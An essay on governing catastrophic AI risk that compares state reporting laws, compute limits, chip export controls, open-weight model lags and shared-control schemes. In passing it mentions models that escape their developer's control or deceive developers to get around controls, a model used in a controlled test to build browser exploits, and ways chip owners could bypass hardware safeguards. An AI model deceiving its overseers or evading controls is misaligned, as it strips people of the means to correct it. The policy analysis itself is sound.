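Counting chips can't show what a company that legitimately owns thousands of them intends to do. Three US states have passed laws that require more disclosure from developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
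|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

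The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries matter because an egoist might never release its most powerful system to the public. New York has a similar rule with quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has also set up a centre to evaluate advanced AI independently, with $55 million in donations and capital.

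Illinois goes furthest by requiring an outside auditor. The auditor must understand the safety of advanced models, examine the developer's internal controls and describe every failure to comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send a copy to the state. But the audit tests whether the developer has obeyed the law, and the law gives developers a good deal of freedom in writing their own safety plans, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak plan.

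The fines are too small to influence someone who wants near-omnipotence. A $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before launch, so the disclosures help only if someone else has the power to act on them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports.

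The definitions also leave gaps. California's law covers catastrophic risks from a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. An AI that helped its owner seize power while obeying every order might do none of these. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, though they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk.

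Whistleblowers may be the best protection against a dangerous owner. California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing employees who report certain dangers or violations, and require large developers to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%. AI agents that can do the work of researchers will make small teams more practical.

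### False alarms and missed plotters

Any system that screens a whole population will mostly accuse innocent people if dangerous people are rare. Suppose that one person in a million is planning mass destruction, and that a test identifies 99% of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Among eight billion people, it would flag 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people, so about one suspect in a thousand would be guilty. It would also miss 80 plotters, any one of whom could cause extinction if the technology can kill everyone.

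Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in the example. A better reply is that an alarm should lead to a second check rather than prison.

The test also produces far fewer false alarms when the authorities watch equipment instead of people. If ten of the world's 1,000 largest computing facilities were hiding a dangerous project, the same test would flag about ten guilty facilities and one innocent one, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. This wouldn't help against a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen. Such a weapon would be the strongest reason to watch everyone, but the test is least useful against it.

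The privacy objection follows the same pattern. Inspecting large data centres intrudes on a few companies and risks leaking their secrets, but hardly affects anyone else, whereas making everyone wear a camera around their neck would affect everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that people who felt constantly watched might become bland and conformist, and that an intolerant majority could use the system against unpopular beliefs or ways of life. The system he imagines would blur intimate images, could hide people's identities until investigators need them, and would monitor the officers too, but these protections depend on the people who run it wanting to keep them.

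### When the monitor becomes the danger

A body that could watch everyone and stop anything would hold something close to absolute power. An egoist would find taking control of that body much more attractive than the extinction gamble, because it offers a similar prize with little risk of killing everyone. Bostrom warns that a world government could become a "single point of failure". If an extreme ideology or a special interest captured it, the new rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

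The larger the original risk, the easier it is to justify the danger of the monitor being captured. Suppose that a monitor would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, and that a world under a captured monitor would be worth a fifth as much as a free one. Creating the monitor is worthwhile if the chance of capture is below about 11%. If the original risk is only 2% and the monitor still cuts it to 1%, the chance of capture must be below about 1.3%.

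Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the risk would be lower than if the AI race continued. This is a judgement, not a measurement. Their design does divide power between the United States and China, which would each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to trust the other or a single world agency. But this division protects citizens much less than it protects the two governments from each other, because both governments might want to control their own citizens.

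Someone who took control of an agency that could only count chips and inspect data centres would gain far less than someone who took control of a system for watching and arresting anyone on Earth. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower kind of monitoring for any technology that still depends on rare equipment.

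## Does restricting access to dangerous technologies work?

People who can't obtain a dangerous technology can't gamble with it, however much they want near-omnipotence. Penalties and rewards, by contrast, work only if they change an agent's calculation, so their effect depends on the agent's utility function. A threat of arrest that deters one agent may not deter another who values the prize more.

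Most restrictions only make access slower, riskier or more expensive. The agents who most want what a technology could give them will put up with the most delay, danger and expense to get it. A control that stops nearly all curious amateurs may therefore stop a much smaller share of the people who would accept a 97% risk of human extinction.

### Nuclear materials

Governments have restricted access to nuclear weapons for about eighty years. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make, so governments can control the material even though the basic principles have been public for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members, countries with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on, and countries without them accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency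 monitors over 700 declared facilities and has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place.

Four countries have acquired nuclear weapons outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. The treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries lower than it would have been, although nobody can check what would have happened without it. As far as anyone knows, no private group has built a nuclear bomb.

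Stopping a determined government can take much more than inspections. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel reportedly used a cyberweapon, Stuxnet, to destroy many of its centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Four extra countries have acquired nuclear weapons despite restrictions on access. The world has survived this partly because none of them could become nearly omnipotent by using its weapons. The same record of restricting access would be far too weak for a technology that lets any one holder kill everyone.

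### Secrets and synthetic DNA

Governments and scientists can also withhold the knowledge needed to build dangerous technologies. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy violates free speech.

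Secrecy works best for details that only a large laboratory could rediscover. It worked badly for strong encryption, which the United States treated as a military export until 1996 and which anyone with a phone now has.

Scientists sometimes restrict their own research without a law requiring it. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, biologists adopted voluntary guidelines that ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Such guidelines can prevent mistakes by well-meaning people, but an egoist would have no reason to follow them.

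DNA companies' checks on customers and orders are only as good as those of the least careful company, because a buyer turned away by nine companies can go to a tenth. They are also better at stopping outsiders than insiders. A virologist at a respected laboratory has legitimate reasons to order parts of a dangerous virus, so an egoist in that job would probably pass a customer check.

### Advanced chips

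Advanced AI chips are easier to control than most goods because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has used export controls to limit which countries can buy the best chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. American companies would have bought a large share anyway, so the controls explain only part of this gap.

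Some chips reach China despite US export controls. Since 2025, US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling Nvidia chips there. An H100 costs about $30,000 and fits in a suitcase, so customs officers will miss some. Training a leading model on smuggled chips is much harder than smuggling a few, because it takes thousands of chips, a building to house them and a large supply of electricity.

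### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can control who uses it. The developer can offer the riskiest abilities, such as finding flaws in software, only to customers it has vetted, and can cut off anyone who misuses them. It gives up this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

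Keeping the best models private delays wider access by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag of the leading downloadable models by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the lag would nearly double if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. The true lag may be longer, because companies can reach a score with a private model long before they release anything.

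Estimates for cybersecurity are higher. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a gap of six to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but only four to six months on public ones, which developers can more easily train their models to pass.

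In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai decided to wait two weeks before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because it was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By November, researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 in a controlled test to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Two weeks is enough time for some extra safety tests, but the company couldn't control how people used the model after it published the weights.

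Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, take up about 1.5 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A criminal gang could rent or buy this hardware, but most individuals couldn't. Smaller models that run on a single chip score much lower.

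### The 2025 draft agreement

Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to stop developers from creating dangerous models in the first place. It would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations required:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or add more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing one.
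- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²² operations, developers could train models without permission.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The agreement would allow exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

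The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but argue that limits on chips would soon fail without this ban. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If this continues for four more years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the agreement would leave unmonitored, could then train it in about 18 days instead of four years.

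Officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. This may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international programme did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War. It would be much harder to notice a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

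Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the limit into a declared facility, and would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips again. The limit also covers memory, which would help restrict the use of models people have already downloaded. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, too little to hold Kimi K3's weights, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could run the full model only by keeping part of it in slower storage.

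If inspectors suspected a hidden site, the country would have to let them in within 24 hours. But each such inspection would need the consent of the agreement's executive council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the agreement offers asylum.

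A country that caught someone breaking the rules could start with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. This threat might work against a small country or a company, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

### Aguirre's looser limits

The physicist Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, also wants to prevent superintelligence, but would allow much larger models. His main proposals, in the chapter "How to not build AGI", include a limit on how fast an AI system can run, because a very fast model could be dangerous even if its training was modest.

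| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Oversight of training begins at | 10²² operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Limit on running speed | No fixed limit | 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) |
| Closer checks on clusters begin at | 16 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned if it advances general AI | No general ban, but the limits can fall |

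Aguirre would ban only what exceeds these limits, and regulate the rest according to its abilities. Developers would need official approval of their safety plan before training a system that combines high autonomy, wide generality and expert-level intelligence, but could freely train a system with only one of these features. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details* counts the compute used to train a larger model towards the total for any smaller model trained on its output, to stop developers from using the smaller model to get round the limit.

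His limits would disrupt fewer companies, but they would have to fall quickly. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in just over six years. By then, the limit would have to be as low as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft just to keep permitted models from becoming more capable than they are today.

The two plans also differ on whether chips can enforce the rules themselves. Aguirre wants each chip to report its location, connect only to approved chips and stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing its licence. He thinks current chips have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could bypass today's protections and that reliable ones would take two to five years to develop. Their caution seems wiser here, because an egoist who owns the chips could spend months looking for a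 weakness.

### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose that N people or groups have access to a technology that could kill everyone, and that each has an independent chance q of gambling with it. The chance that none of them gambles is (1 − q)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

| Chance that each holder gambles | 5 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders | 10,000 holders |
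|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

When the total risk is small, removing 90% of the holders helps about as much as making each of them 90% less likely to gamble. Restricting access is often easier, since governments can count chips more easily than they can change people's characters. The formula overstates the danger if holders think alike, because they are then more likely to gamble together or not at all.

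By the same calculation, a short lag achieves little by itself. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance of gambling per year, and five companies have sole access to a dangerous model for three months. The chance that one of them gambles in that time is about 0.1%. If somebody then publishes an equally capable model that 10,000 groups can run, the chance rises to 57% within a month. The three months would help only if people used them to prepare, for example by fixing the software that the model could attack.

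### The few who keep access

So far, we have assumed that everyone with access is equally likely to gamble. But people who want near-omnipotence will work hardest to get and keep access, so they may be over-represented among those who still have it under a restriction.

Restricting access to a dangerous technology achieves very little if the people most likely to gamble with it keep their access. Suppose that 1,000 groups hold a technology. Ambitious people run five of them, and each of those five has a 10% chance of gambling. The other 995 each have a 0.01% chance. The chance that at least one group gambles is then 46.5%. Taking the technology away from the 995 ordinary groups lowers this only to 41%, while taking it from the five ambitious ones lowers it to 9.5%.

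Restricting access to a dangerous technology can make the people who still have it more willing to gamble. When 1,000 groups have the same technology, none of them can expect to rule the others. If success is then worth only twice the status quo, each group would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. If just five groups have it and success is worth 35 times the status quo, each would accept a risk of up to 97.1%.

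This is a realistic concern for AI. Scher and colleagues warn that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* says that many of those developing advanced AI want money, power or both, but gives no evidence of how many would risk extinction to get them. Critics of restriction can reasonably reply that publishing models prevents a few companies from controlling everything, but if a model could help any one user kill everyone, publishing it would give thousands of people that ability instead of a few.

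### Sharing control

One remedy is to require several people to agree before anyone can use the technology. Suppose five people hold it and each has an independent 10% chance of wanting to gamble. If any of them can act alone, the chance that somebody gambles is 41%. If three of the five must agree, it falls to 0.9%, and if all five must agree, to 0.001%.

Requiring unanimity also makes it easy to block a useful project. If each of the five holders has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe and valuable project, the project has a 59% chance of unanimous approval but a 99.1% chance of getting at least three votes. A majority rule therefore prevents most reckless gambles without giving every holder a veto.

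These figures depend on the five people judging independently. A chief executive who chooses the other four could pick people who share the same ambitions or are afraid to disagree. The draft agreement's rule that American and Chinese inspectors must both approve larger training runs is more robust, because neither government chooses the other's inspectors and each has a strong reason to stop the other from gaining sole control.

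Public oversight could involve people with no stake in the project. Current reporting laws mainly give officials information, whereas Aguirre's licences would let them refuse permission before training begins. He also wants independent auditors to examine the most capable systems and judges to be able to order a halt. These powers would help against a reckless company, but much less against a government that wanted the technology for itself, since that government would issue the licences.

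### Stopping everyone

A general halt avoids the problem of choosing whom to trust, because nobody would have the technology and so nobody could gamble with it. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until years of research have solved the problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. World leaders might also require safeguards against unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the halt, so it could last decades.

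A halt by one country would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese downloadable model is now only three months behind the leading American systems on the market. If both countries stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years, unless the two persuaded or forced the rest of the world to join them.

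Secret projects are the main weakness of a worldwide halt. If everyone else has stopped, a cheat has no competitors and a better chance of gaining sole control, which makes cheating more attractive to anyone who can hide enough chips. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a hidden project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

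The usual objection to a halt is that delay harms people, especially those who will die before it ends. Aguirre concedes that waiting longer for cures is a "real cost". He thinks it is smaller than it looks, because researchers could still use specialised AI to develop medicines, and almost everyone would eventually share the benefits if humanity later built something more powerful safely. But "almost everyone" is too optimistic if the halt lasts for decades, because someone with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying has less than an even chance of surviving thirty years. A long halt would therefore give older people with access to hidden chips a strong selfish reason to break it.
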